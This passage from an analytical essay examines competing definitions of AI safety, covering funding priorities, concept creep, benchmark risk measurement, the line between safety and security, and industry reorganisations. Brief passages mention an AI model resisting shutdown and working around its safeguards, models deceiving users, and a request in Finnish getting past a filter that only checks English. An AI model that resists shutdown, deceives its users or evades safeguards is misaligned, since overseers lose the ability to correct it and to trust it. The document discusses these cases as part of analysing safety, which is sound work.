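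But the connection between the two people here is a shared cause. Models also write decent limericks because of the text they learned from, and nobody thinks that improving the limericks is AI safety research. The example shows that the size of the harm is a poor way to draw the boundary, but not that the aim of preventing harm is a good way to draw it.

People don't usually define fields by aim alone, either. Brake designers, lawyers who draft drink-driving laws and doctors who study exhaust fumes all aim to reduce harm from cars, but most people wouldn't count the doctors' work as road safety.

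The step from beating two rival definitions to beating all of them is weaker still. It holds up fairly well against narrower definitions. For example, limiting AI safety to harm that developers didn't intend would exclude tests of whether a model helps terrorists, which are now a central part of the field. Against broader definitions, Harding and Kirk-Giannini say only that it is difficult to see what would unite the extra projects, but in some cases it isn't. The definition "research that aims to prevent harm or injustice from AI" would add work on people's right to appeal against a computer's decision, and it seems about as unified as their own.

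### Three imagined communities

For purpose B, Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three ways of organising research:

- In the Safe Scenario, the research community ranks projects by how much it expects them to reduce harm from AI. Governments consult people according to how much they know about reducing that harm.
- In the Catastrophic Scenario, both choices depend only on catastrophic harm from future systems.
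- In the Engineering Scenario, the community ranks projects by expected harm reduction but considers only those that use recognisable engineering methods, and governments consult only engineers.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. A good definition of AI safety helps to reduce harm from AI.
2. The definition people use affects which projects they prioritise and which experts they consult.
3. The community in the Safe Scenario would be quite effective at reducing harm, because it makes both choices on that basis alone.
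4. The other two communities would be less effective, because they would automatically pass over some useful projects and experts.
5. Any other way of making these choices would probably be less effective too.
6. The Safe Scenario is what the Safety Conception looks like in practice.
7. Therefore the Safety Conception serves purpose B best.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini give further reasons to avoid the two restricted communities. Research on existing systems is easier to do and to check. In the Catastrophic Scenario, researchers could justify this work only by arguing that its results will carry over to future systems, and in practice the people who make that argument already worry about catastrophe. Companies could also engage in "safety-washing" by talking about safety in the narrow sense while resisting useful regulation or ignoring research that falls outside that sense.

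### Would the definition produce the community?

The Safe Scenario wins almost by definition, since a community that always chooses whatever it expects to reduce harm the most will do well at reducing harm. But this doesn't help the community decide what to choose, just as advice to buy the shares with the highest expected return doesn't help an investor choose shares.

Adopting the Safety Conception might not produce such a community, because the definition determines which projects belong to the field but doesn't rank them. A foundation could accept the definition and then divide its money equally among all applicants, or give it all to famous universities. Similarly, medicine has always included tropical diseases, but drug companies neglected many of them for decades because the patients were poor.

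Harding and Kirk-Giannini's account of the field makes this problem worse. They think many researchers would already accept the Safety Conception but don't apply it. If so, persuading people to accept the definition achieves little. Harding and Kirk-Giannini therefore also want people to apply it, but the definition doesn't explain how to get them to change their behavior.

Conversely, a foundation might use "AI safety" only for engineering but fund lawyers and philosophers from a second budget called "AI governance". Its spending would then be broad despite its narrow definition. The label probably has some effect, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't investigate the empirical question of how much harm a better one would prevent.

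The effect might even be the opposite. According to the forum post *Alignment and safety part one*, the Trump administration and technology interests have conflated "AI safety" with "wokeness" to dismiss widely held worries about unemployment and human extinction. The post adds that this was easier because racial and gender bias were major targets of early safety work on language models. This is one writer's reading of American politics, but if it is right, a definition that includes bias could make some governments less willing to act on anything called AI safety, which would count against the definition under purpose B.

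### When reviewers can't judge the work

Harding and Kirk-Giannini assume that considering more projects can only help. That is true if a funder can tell which projects are good, but an engineer may find a philosopher's proposal hard to judge.

Suppose a foundation can fund three of six projects. The three engineering projects would reduce harm by 10, 8 and 5 units, and the three from philosophy and law would reduce it by 9, 7 and 1. If the foundation knows this and considers all six, it funds the projects that reduce harm by 10, 9 and 8 units, for a total of 27. If it considers only engineering, the total is 10 + 8 + 5 = 23, which is 4 units lower, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini would expect.

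Now suppose the foundation's reviewers are engineers who can rank the engineering projects but not the other three. If they pick one of those three at random, it will be worth (9 + 7 + 1)/3, or about 5.7, on average.

| What the foundation funds | Harm reduced |
|---|---|
| The three best projects | 27 |
| The three engineering projects | 23 |
| The two best engineering projects and one blind choice | 23.7 on average |
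| The best engineering project and two blind choices | 21.3 on average |

One blind choice is slightly better than sticking to engineering, but two are worse. The result also depends on the number of bad proposals. If the foundation received one more philosophy proposal and it was worthless, a blind choice would be worth only 4.25 on average. Even one blind choice would then bring the total down to 22.25, and the engineering-only rule would be the better policy.

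Harding and Kirk-Giannini could reasonably reply that a foundation that really ranked projects by expected harm reduction would know it couldn't tell the philosophy proposals apart. It would value each at 5.7, fund only one, and get the best result its knowledge allowed. A ban on outsiders helps only if the reviewers misjudge their proposals. For example, if every philosophy proposal is so well written that it seems to be worth 9, the reviewers will fund two and end up with 21.3.

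The example also suggests a better remedy than a ban. If the foundation hired someone who could identify only the project worth 1, it could choose at random between the other two and get 26 on average. Most of the benefit of expert judgement comes from rejecting the worst proposal, and a philosopher on the review panel could presumably do that.

*Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence about how well safety researchers judge unfamiliar work. The study surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them about research on human subjects, such as interviews and behavioural experiments. Technical researchers rated uncertainty about methods as an obstacle to doing such research at 1.9 on a scale from 0 to 4, while sociotechnical researchers rated it at 0.87. The technical researchers also saw less advantage in human studies over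 benchmarks and simulations.

This suggests that engineers tend to undervalue outsiders' work, a mistake that an engineering-only rule would make worse. But the survey can't show which group is right about the value of human studies. Some people outside the technical group also criticized these studies harshly, including a governance researcher who called existing experiments on how people interact with AI "really methodologically poorly designed". The survey also provides little evidence about philosophy, since only ten of the 93 respondents mainly did normative research, and Bo and colleagues left them out of most comparisons because there were too few.

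Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue against the catastrophic definition by remarking that work on existing systems is easier to check. This causes them some trouble, because if being easy to check counts in a project's favour, it also favours experiments over most conceptual work. A funder that supports only engineering could cite the remark in its own defence.

### Good aims and accidental successes

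Under the Safety Conception, whether a project counts as AI safety research depends only on its aim, not on how well it works. Suppose a company improves its chatbot's Hindi to sell more subscriptions, and as a result fewer people in India misunderstand its advice about medicine doses. This work prevents harm, but it isn't AI safety research because that wasn't its aim. Someone who tries to stop a model from lying by adding "please be honest" to every prompt is doing AI safety research, even though the method is poor.

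For purpose A this is acceptable, because other fields work the same way. Testing a cancer drug that turns out to be useless is still cancer research. Wilhelm Röntgen was doing physics when he discovered X-rays, even though doctors later benefited from them.

It is more awkward for purpose B. If the community in the Safe Scenario considers only projects with the right aim, it will pass over the Hindi project, which is the kind of automatic exclusion Harding and Kirk-Giannini object to. If it considers every project that might reduce harm, it isn't following their definition. They could answer that the project acquires the right aim when a foundation pays for better Hindi to prevent medical mistakes. That seems fair, but then whether the work is AI safety research can depend on who is paying for it.

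Harding and Kirk-Giannini also complain that, under the catastrophic definition, two papers could report similar experiments and only one could be presented as safety research, because only one discussed future systems. Their own definition has a milder version of this problem. Two teams could run the same experiment on why a model makes things up, one to protect patients and the other to sell a better product, and only the first would be doing AI safety. Almost anyone can honestly claim to want less harm, so the definition excludes few researchers, but it also does little to stop a company from describing ordinary product development as safety research.

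### Wrongs that aren't harms

Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the Safety Conception leaves out many moral questions about AI, in reply to the worry that it includes them all. Much research on AI concerns power and legitimacy, meaning who is entitled to make decisions for others. Some concerns explanations that people deserve even if those explanations prevent no harm. Research on accountability is often about justice for people an AI system has already harmed. Other researchers want to use AI to improve life, for instance through new forms of political representation.

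Suppose a city lets an AI system allocate its public housing, and the system does this more accurately than officials did. The residents never agreed to it and can't vote it out. A philosopher who asks whether the city has the right to do this may not be trying to reduce harm, in which case her work isn't AI safety research. If the system turns down a family and they want to know why so they can appeal, research on how to explain the decision to them may not be AI safety research either.

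Harding and Kirk-Giannini accept these exclusions and use them to show that their definition isn't trivial. But they also say that research on the private concentration of power "clearly belongs" to AI safety. The two statements are consistent if the field covers the damage that powerful companies do but not whether they are entitled to their power. A single paper will often discuss both. Harding and Kirk-Giannini allow a project to belong to several fields at once, which solves the classification problem, but a government adviser who asks only for the part about harm will still miss the argument about entitlement.

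Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, noticed something similar in a speech by Kamala Harris, then the US vice president. Harris wanted policy to address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals and communities. Many people applauded this position, which is close to the Safety Conception, but Chen observed that the speech still firmly anchored policymaking to "safe AI".

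An obvious solution is to count injustice as a harm. The meaning of "harm" is already disputed. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns, Stoneham and colleagues, 2025) reports growing pressure from governments and researchers to include systemic harms as well as the physical ones that safety engineers traditionally deal with. If living under a system that nobody voted for is a harm, the housing question becomes AI safety research, and Harding and Kirk-Giannini can no longer use it as an example of what their definition excludes. The boundary of the field is therefore only as clear as the word "harm", which philosophers and safety engineers define differently.

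According to a footnote in *What Is AI Safety?*, AI safety research takes for granted that an outcome is harmful and that researchers can, given enough information, measure whether it occurs. Research that challenges either assumption is often outside the field. This is a further difficulty for philosophers, who are especially likely to challenge them, for instance by asking whether it is wrong for a chatbot to persuade people with true but one-sided facts. A paper on that question still counts as AI safety research under the definition if the philosopher wrote it to make chatbots less harmful, but not if she was only curious about the answer.

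### Harm to AI systems

The definition doesn't specify who must be harmed. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's examples all involve people, society or the environment. But they define the field in terms of harm from the "development and deployment" of AI systems, and if a model could suffer, training it might cause such harm. Read literally, the definition therefore includes research on whether models can suffer and how to prevent it.

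Purpose B suggests a narrower reading, because it concerns harm that AI systems cause. When a company's training methods make a model suffer, the company, not the model, causes the harm. Other definitions leave the matter open. The online essay *Safe AI and moral AI* calls an AI system safe if it doesn't unduly harm or endanger humans "and, perhaps, other sentient beings".

Including AI systems among the possible victims would give the field two conflicting aims. Thornley wants agents that let people switch them off. If switching off an agent harmed it, his research would protect people but harm the agent, and a researcher who opposed him on the agent's behalf would also be doing AI safety. A field can contain such conflicts, as medicine does when a treatment helps a mother and endangers her baby. But ranking projects by how much harm they prevent would then require deciding how much an AI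 system's suffering matters compared with a person's, and there is no agreed way to do that.

### Should catastrophe come first?

Many safety researchers will object that the Safe Scenario is more dangerous than the Catastrophic Scenario, because work on extinction would have to compete with work on everything else. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that the community in the Safe Scenario will still put research on catastrophe first if it is the best way to reduce harm, though not automatically. They add in passing that they suspect this research won't turn out to have more merit than other work, but they give no estimate to support this.

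Many people disagree with this definition. The forum post *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe?*, following Yudkowsky, counts a system as safe if using it has at most a 50% chance of killing over a billion people. By that standard, a system that cheated every borrower on Earth would count as safe if it didn't kill them. *Safe AI and moral AI* is less extreme, but also says avoiding extinction and other large catastrophes is particularly important for safety.

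*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) explains why the two sides rank risks so differently, while warning that both "sides" are stereotypes. People who worry about catastrophe generally think someone will eventually be able to build machines that nobody can control, while those who focus on social harms tend to think the chance of this in the foreseeable future is negligible. Their values also differ. The first group mostly wants to protect as many people as possible, including future generations, and the second gives priority to people who are already badly off.

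Ranking projects on their merits doesn't settle this disagreement, because people who all rank by expected harm reduction can still choose different projects. Suppose one project would lower the chance of human extinction by one in a million, and another would correct a biased hospital system and save 500 lives. With eight billion people alive, the first project saves 8,000 lives on average. Someone who thinks extinction is a thousand times less likely might put the reduction at one in a billion, which saves eight. Counting future generations would make both figures enormously larger, while giving extra weight to disadvantaged patients would favour the hospital project.

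The disagreement may be smaller among researchers than in public debate. Respondents in Bo and colleagues' survey rated four risks by likelihood and severity. They rated human extinction and biased decisions higher than the other two, and respondents from different disciplines largely agreed. But most respondents had attended a conference meant to bring the two sides together, so the survey probably included few of the fiercest partisans.

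Someone who accepts everything Harding and Kirk-Giannini say about merit might still want to set money aside for research on preventing catastrophe. A review panel can check next year whether the hospital treats its patients more fairly, but it can never point to an extinction that a project prevented. A panel that wants visible results may therefore neglect catastrophe research even if its members think it is worth more. This is a reason to give that research a separate budget within the field, but not to exclude the hospital project from AI safety.

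Roytburg and Miller describe an opposing argument, that attention to unlikely future catastrophes takes money and talent away from helping people who are suffering now. Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't need this claim, because they ask only that nobody decide the question in advance by choosing a definition of AI safety.

### What became of the recommendations

Harding and Kirk-Giannini end with practical advice:

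- Researchers on social harms and on catastrophic harms should publish and present their work in the same places, and if existing journals and conferences can't accommodate both, people should create new ones.
- Researchers should follow relevant work on the other side. Those who study toxic output should keep up with research on the mechanisms inside models, and those who study AI deception should draw on research on misinformation.
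- AI companies shouldn't have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams.
- Funders should be open to research that doesn't present itself as reducing catastrophic risk.

All of this advice concerns kinds of harm. A company could follow it without hiring a philosopher or consulting a lawyer, by putting the engineers who test for bias on the same team as those who test for weapons. So although the argument against the engineering definition takes up a good part of the paper, it has little effect on the advice.

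Some of these things have since happened, though there is no sign that the paper caused them. The newest shared venue is the conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, through which Bo and colleagues recruited most of their participants in 2026. Their interviewees liked having such a conference but thought it still leaned towards safety. One said that "the safety groups have money and presence", and another said that the attempt to connect the two sides "didn't quite work this year".

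Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh had anticipated this problem. They use the term "compartmentalized coexistence" for groups that share conferences but talk past one another. They also had a language model read 3,536 safety and ethics papers and score how far each one engaged with the other field and combined the two fields' concerns. They classified 95.4% as disengaged. The label need not imply hostility, because a paper on a narrow technical problem counts as disengaged if it never mentions the other field. They collected the papers by July 2025, so later work can use the figure as a baseline for measuring progress.

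Only 59 papers engaged seriously with the other field and combined its concerns with their own. About 31% of these proposed some form of moral reasoning as a remedy, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. None of the 59 worked on making models robust to attack, while 20% of the disengaged papers did. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that the two fields meet most directly on the question of which values a system should have. That is Gabriel's question, and it gives a better reason to bring in philosophers than anything in Harding and Kirk-Giannini's list of advice. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh don't recommend merging the two communities, because they think separate groups may explore ideas that a forced combination would dilute.

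Anthropic came closest to following the advice about company teams in March 2026, when it set up the Anthropic Institute. Anthropic says the institute combines the team that tests the limits of its models' abilities, a team that studies how people use AI, and a team of economic researchers. Its staff includes machine learning engineers, economists and social scientists.

OpenAI put its safety teams under a vice president of research and safety, according to a Wired report relayed in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026). This brought safety closer to the people who build the models, which isn't what Harding and Kirk-Giannini had asked for. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, and divided the work by subject among existing teams, according to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin,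 2026). OpenAI denies having disbanded the team, but doesn't dispute that senior staff in different areas now lead the work.

Google already had a team of the kind that Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend. It tested models for chemical, biological and nuclear risks and also studied chatbots' psychological effects on their users, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind’s 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. In August 2026, Google decided to move the team into its lobbying and public policy division. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* reports that members feared losing their independence and their access to the people developing Google's models. Google denied that the move would affect its safety programmes. In 2024, it had moved other responsibility teams into DeepMind so that they would be "closer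 to where the models are built" (*Building for our AI future*).

If the staff are right, a team can cover every kind of harm and still lose influence because of where it sits in the company. Bristow and colleagues defend separate teams, suggesting that institutions can resolve disagreements about priorities by making different teams responsible for different concerns. A small team that works only on bias can't lose its whole budget to a colleague worried about bioweapons, as could easily happen in a combined team.

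There is less evidence on funding. One researcher interviewed by Bo and colleagues, who helps review grant applications, saw promising movement towards funding sociotechnical research, but that is one person's impression. Opening a grant to everyone may not be enough, because some research costs far more than the work it competes with. Another interviewee had planned a study of how people interact with AI, which would have cost an estimated $300,000, but had to abandon it after losing a major grant. A third estimated that a typical computational paper costs less than $1,000.

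## 2025 and 2026: the reply from safety science

Harding and Kirk-Giannini would count any work that aims to reduce harm from AI as AI safety. Some researchers who study machine safety in general worry that the word "safety" is now too broad to guide engineers. Others complain that AI safety researchers have borrowed the word from engineering without adopting most of the discipline.

### A widening word

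In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" for the gradual widening of concepts to do with harm. One of his examples is bullying, which in the 1970s meant aggression among children that was deliberate, repeated and aimed at someone weaker. People later applied the word to milder cases, such as a single act or an unintended one (vertical creep), and to new kinds of case, such as office workers who shun a colleague (horizontal creep).

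Fearnley and Habli argue that the meaning of "safety" has crept in both directions in talk about AI. Their baseline is the definition safety engineers usually use, which also appears in international standards for electronic systems and cars: freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment. Harm to health traditionally meant death, broken bones, burns and severe psychological injury such as trauma.

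Safety has spread horizontally to injustice, such as a hiring system that treats some races unfairly, and to human extinction. It has also spread vertically to anxiety, low mood and dependence on chatbots. The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems that are likely to cause psychological harm, and some scholars think the ban should cover effects on general mental health. Fearnley and Habli think the technology drove much of the change. AI systems can make their users lonely or spread rumours about an election, while a nuclear plant's control system follows fixed rules inside a closed building.

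Extinction is as much an addition to the engineers' definition of safety as bias is. So someone who thinks AI safety is really about catastrophe can't use that definition to accuse bias researchers of stretching the word.

Extinction fits the baseline better than Fearnley and Habli allow, because killing everybody is a harm to human health. They reply that existential risk also includes the loss of human autonomy and of the ability to create a worthwhile future. These losses are a new kind of harm, but they matter only in scenarios where people survive. A plague designed with AI would be an old kind of harm on a much larger scale.

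AI safety also did not start at the baseline and move away from it, as the word "creep" implies. Yampolskiy was already warning about extinction when he proposed AI safety engineering. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, trace the broad use of "AI safety" to worries about artificial general intelligence in the mid-2000s. Fearnley and Habli acknowledge in a footnote that they are partly comparing safety in general with AI safety in particular, so part of what they describe is a difference between two fields rather than a change in one.

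### What a wide concept costs

Fearnley and Habli see two benefits in the widening. It encourages people who manage risk to consider more kinds of harm and how those harms interact. It could also improve safety cases, most of which have dealt with physical harm. If "safe" can mean many things, a developer has to explain which harms it has reduced to an acceptable level, and for whom.

They also see two drawbacks, overload and conflict. After Britain's AI summit in 2023, John Tasioulas, the director of Oxford's institute for AI ethics, complained that its declaration had stretched safety to include human rights and the UN's development goals, "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti compared this to asking the US agency that protects workers from injury to also prevent discrimination. Some researchers who work on reliable systems don't want to be associated with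 longtermism, and some critics doubt that the "AI safety" community contributes anything.

The benefit to safety cases is less certain than the drawbacks. A wide concept of safety gives developers a reason to be specific, but it also lets them be vague, as governments were in the document Tasioulas complained about.

Another drawback Fearnley and Habli mention is that a wide concept of safety can hide trade-offs. Suppose one version of a medical chatbot scores 90 out of 100 for avoiding injuries and 50 for treating patients equally, while another scores 70 for both. If equal treatment is part of safety and the company averages the scores, both versions get 70 for safety. A hospital that saw only the average wouldn't know it had to choose between fewer injuries and more equal treatment.

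They don't say whether the widening is progress. They warn that a concept of safety covering everything would be useless in practice, and that one limited to traditional safety science would miss real harms. Even if they had sided with the traditional definition, that would have limited the kinds of harm the field covers, not the methods it uses.

### Tests that don't measure risk

There is now better evidence for Holtman's complaint that safety researchers do too little real engineering. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), first published in January and since revised, reviews 210 safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. It compares them with the engineering measure of risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity.

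Yu and colleagues found that 170 of the benchmarks, or 81%, test only for known problems with prepared questions. Another 33 look for new examples of a familiar kind of problem, and only two look for problems nobody had anticipated. For 166 of the benchmarks, or 79%, the main or only result is the share of answers that pass or fail. Just 36 distinguish harms by severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for their scale. Yu and colleagues coded the benchmarks by hand and describe the exact counts as indicative.

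A failure rate can look like a probability of harm. But if a model fails 5% of test questions, it doesn't follow that 5% of its conversations are harmful, because the test's authors chose how many dangerous questions to include. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of questions a model answers when it should refuse by the share of real conversations that contain such questions. They illustrate this with an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, and a collection of real chatbot conversations. The last column here applies their formula:

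| Type of question | Refused in the test | Such questions per million | Answered per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 500 | 11 |
| Hate | 95.1% | 1,400 | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 7,900 | 1,533 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 59,300 | 9,014 |

The model's failure rate is about seven times as high on sexual content as on self-harm, but people ask for sexual content so much more that the model produces about 800 times as many failures there. Yu and colleagues print figures equivalent to 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content. These figures don't follow from their formula, and they reverse the order of the two largest problems.

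The table still leaves out severity, and 11 answers about self-harm could easily be worse than 9,000 erotic stories. Yu and colleagues use a copyright example to show how an engineer might include it. A medium-sized service receives 3.6 million questions a year, and about 1%, or 36,000, are attempts to trick the model into copying protected work. If the model fails on 0.6% of these, it copies protected work 216 times. About 0.2% of those cases end in a lawsuit, or 0.43 lawsuits a year, and damages average $31,591, so the expected cost is about $13,600 a year.

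This calculation is possible because the law puts a price on copyright infringement. Most of the harms that safety researchers worry about have no such price. For a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues used a clinical scale from 0 to 3 and asked experts how much each level should count. The experts chose weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so one case at level 3 counts as much as ten at level 1. Engineers can calculate with these weights, but they can't find them by measuring the model more carefully.

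In the same trial, which model is safer depends on what "safe" means. In conversations about suicide attempts that caused injury, an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model each gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. Yu and colleagues estimate that the OpenAI model's total burden of potential harm was about 14 times as large, mainly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. But the burden per conversation was higher for Anthropic's model, at about 0.52, than for OpenAI's, at about 0.34. A health ministry deciding which company to talk to first needs the total, while a parent choosing a chatbot needs the figure per conversation. Neither should rely on these figures much, because the AI system that graded the answers agreed exactly with an expert on only 77% of a sample of 30.

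Yu and colleagues want more engineering in AI safety without making the field smaller. They define AI safety as the effort to prevent or mitigate harm from AI systems, which is close to Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition. They also want benchmarks to state whose values determine what counts as harm, and want affected communities to help revise those benchmarks.

### What accidents teach

Even a benchmark with perfect probabilities would test only the model. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue that safety is a property of the whole system in which people use a model, including the company that builds it. AUC is a common score for how well a model separates one kind of case from another, such as harmful content from harmless. The title adapts that of Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which criticized the car industry for blaming crashes on drivers.

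They take six lessons from past disasters and call them "unlearned", because organisations keep ignoring them:

- Organisations underestimate risks. Some engineers knew that cold weather could make a rubber seal fail on the space shuttle Challenger, but that knowledge didn't stop the launch in 1986.
- Incentives push safety aside. Under business pressure, Boeing suppressed many safety activities for a new subsystem in its 737 MAX, and didn't tell pilots about important differences from an earlier version. Fatal crashes followed.
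- Permanent haste uses up safety margins. At Chernobyl, the staff delayed a safety test into the night so that nearby factories could meet their quotas, and the late shift didn't recognise the danger this created.
- People hide bad news. When an internal test showed that rising interest rates could hurt Silicon Valley Bank, its risk department changed the assumptions in its model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later.
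- Safe components don't guarantee a safe system, because parts that each work as intended can interact badly.
- Organisations blame the operator. After Air France flight 447 crashed, investigators blamed the pilots, partly because the autopilot hadn't failed in any way that its certification recognised.

The fifth lesson is the most important for AI, because developers often make a model safer by adding parts to it. Suppose a company gives its chatbot a filter that reliably blocks dangerous requests in English and a tool that accurately translates other languages into English. If the filter checks each message before the tool translates it, a dangerous request in Finnish gets through. Both parts work as their designers specified, so testing each one separately wouldn't find the problem.

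The disasters are weaker evidence for the lessons about organisations. Kroll and colleagues chose cases where something had gone badly wrong and looked for what came before. They also say the same conditions are widespread in the technology industry, where most firms never have a disaster. Haste and bad incentives may well make accidents more likely, but a list of accidents can't show by how much. Measuring that would require comparing similar organisations with and without these conditions.

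Kroll and colleagues give a more encouraging example. Large online services rarely go down, even though they change constantly and are too complicated for anyone to understand fully. Their engineers use an error budget. If a service promises to be available 99.9% of the time, it can be down for about 43 minutes in a 30-day month. Once it has used up those minutes, the company delays new features until the service is stable. Managers agree to this rule before they know which launch it will delay, which makes it harder to argue with.

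This example counts against the idea that AI changes too fast for engineering methods. But an outage is obvious within minutes and costs the company money, while a developer that wanted an error budget for deception would first have to detect the deception. Kroll and colleagues accept that such a rule depends on managers' commitment, and that a company whose interests conflict with safety may need regulation.

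### Safety and security

Engineers usually distinguish safety from security by intention. According to Lin and colleagues, safety concerns unintended harm and security concerns deliberate attacks. In their example, Alice sends Bob a message over a noisy line. She adds a checksum, a number calculated from the message, and Bob repeats the calculation to see whether the message has changed. This detects noise, but an attacker can change the message and calculate a new checksum to match. To stop the attacker, Alice has to use a key that only she and Bob know.

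Random faults and deliberate attacks need different mathematics. A typical 32-bit checksum misses about one in four billion randomly scrambled messages, and an engineer can put that figure in a safety case. But an attacker who knows the method can get an altered message past the checksum every time. Multiplying small probabilities of failure makes sense when failures are independent, but an attacker will look for a way to make all the safeguards fail together.

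Safety and security also depend on each other. Lin and colleagues point out that someone who hacks a self-driving car can make it crash, and that a medical system can be secure against data theft but unsafe because it is biased.

Singhal (2026), in *The Conscience Fallacy*, published in November, argues that what AI companies call safety is mostly security. He examines their frontier safety frameworks, the documents in which developers define dangerous levels of capability and the safeguards each level requires. He contrasts safety and security in three ways:

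- Standard: safety depends on how much risk society tolerates, while security depends on a policy that the system's owner writes.
- Scope: safety covers the whole system, including its users and the ways they will predictably misuse it. Security protects a boundary, often around a single component.
- End: safety work can stop, at least for a time, when the remaining risk is tolerable. Security against an attacker who adapts never reaches such a point.

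In Singhal's example, a gun in a locked cabinet is secure, but a society is safe from guns because of its laws, training and customs. He compares the companies' frameworks to the cabinet. The developer chooses which risks to track, sets the thresholds and decides whether its own safeguards are good enough. Meta, for instance, promises to keep catastrophic risks "within acceptable levels" that it defines itself.

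The "conscience" in Singhal's title is the judgement that developers train into a model using human-written text, human ratings of its answers, and a document of principles. The fallacy is to think that a system is safe because its model has a conscience. A model can refuse a request that looks dangerous, but it has only the information it receives and can't check what a user will do with an innocent-looking answer. Singhal adds that when such a model "goes rogue", people blame the model and overlook whoever trained it, deployed it and set the limits it broke.

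Singhal considers the objection that the frameworks already assess the risks of deployment and the harm that remains after safeguards. He replies that the developer still judges its own work. His complaint is fair, but it doesn't show that the work is security. A factory owner who decides for himself how many injuries are acceptable, without a regulator, is still doing safety engineering, though badly.

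The boundary between safety and security is hardest to draw for a model that resists being shut down. Lin and colleagues would call this a safety problem, because it comes from the wrong objectives and involves no human attacker. Singhal would call it a security problem, because the model has broken a limit its owner set. Both are partly right, because although nobody is attacking the system, a model that looks for ways around its safeguards will make them fail the way an attacker would. A calculation that assumes random faults will therefore be far too optimistic. Singhal leaves open how well the companies' safeguards work, but accepts that they can reduce risk.

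### Britain renames its institute

On 14 February 2025, the British government announced in *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* that its AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In UK Parliament's *Letter AI Security Institute* (2025), the responsible minister explained that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

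Lin and colleagues give security yet another meaning, defining AI security as protecting the AI system itself. The government was thinking of crime and national security, so its concern was people using AI to attack the public. A fraudster who asks a chatbot for a convincing letter and gets one is a security problem in the government's sense, but may not have attacked the chatbot.

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, told the Commons that the new name better reflected priorities the institute had always had (Kyle, 2025), and Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* quotes him as saying that its work "won't change". But Fearnley and Habli quote an earlier official description of the institute that listed biased outputs, systemic discrimination and influence on democracy among the things relevant to safety. A critic quoted in UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI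 Security Institute* was "deeply concerned" that the government had explicitly removed bias from the institute's scope.

Kyle may have been right about how the staff spent most of their time, but the official description still became narrower, which shows that a government can reverse concept creep when it wants to. The new description narrowed only the kinds of harm the institute covers. The announcement did not limit the institute to engineers, and a criminologist might be more useful there than before.

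### The jet engine

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, expects ordinary engineering to make AI safe through repeated refinement, as it did cars and aeroplanes. *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, a forum post, quotes his remark, made while he was Meta's chief AI scientist, that worrying about aligning superhuman AI today is "like worrying turbojet engine safety in 1920". He says that mistakes along the way may hurt some people but "will not wipe out humanity".

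He made the same comparison in a 2023 TIME interview, *Yann LeCun*. Anyone can imagine hundreds of ways for a turbojet to blow up, he said, but designing a reliable one takes expertise. He added that nobody would have put a thousand people on the first transatlantic jet without testing it.

LeCun is right that listing possible failures is much easier than preventing them, and that it is hard to make a machine safe before anyone knows how it will work. His comparison with aviation also explains why much of AI safety should be engineering. But TIME's editors added that the trial and error behind modern air safety killed thousands of passengers. Aviation could learn from its crashes because other people were still alive to investigate them. LeCun assumes the same will be true of AI's mistakes, which Bostrom and others dispute, so the comparison can't settle the disagreement.

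New autonomous systems also lack two things that helped aviation engineers. One is a relevant record of accidents. If a machine runs n times without failing, and the runs are independent and alike, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 3/n of the time. Three million safe runs suggest a failure rate below one in a million. A popular chatbot can have that many conversations very quickly, so for common uses AI has far more data than aviation had. But those conversations reveal little about what the next model will do when its developer lets it run a company's computers for a week. The record would also miss failures in which a model successfully deceived its users.

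The other is a fixed specification. Aircraft engineers can say in advance how much thrust an engine should produce and at what temperatures it must work, but an assistant that does whatever its user asks has no equivalent specification. Yu and colleagues write that AI's "safety requirements cannot be fully specified in advance", because people can't settle their priorities until they see real choices.

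LeCun proposes building in objectives that a system can't violate. He thinks designing these guardrails is less difficult than people suppose, because it is "somewhat similar to designing laws for people". Legislatures don't leave the design of laws to engineers, so if the comparison is right, his proposal needs lawyers and people who can argue about what the rules should permit.

### Engineering that includes people

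LeCun and the safety scientists mean different things by engineering. LeCun attributes the safety of turbojets to thermodynamics and mechanical engineering. Kroll and colleagues also mention checklists, flight recorders and rules that let aviation workers report hazards without being punished. They want to treat "social and organizational dynamics as first-order engineering concerns", and they count managers' incentives, company culture, and political and economic pressures as parts of an AI system.

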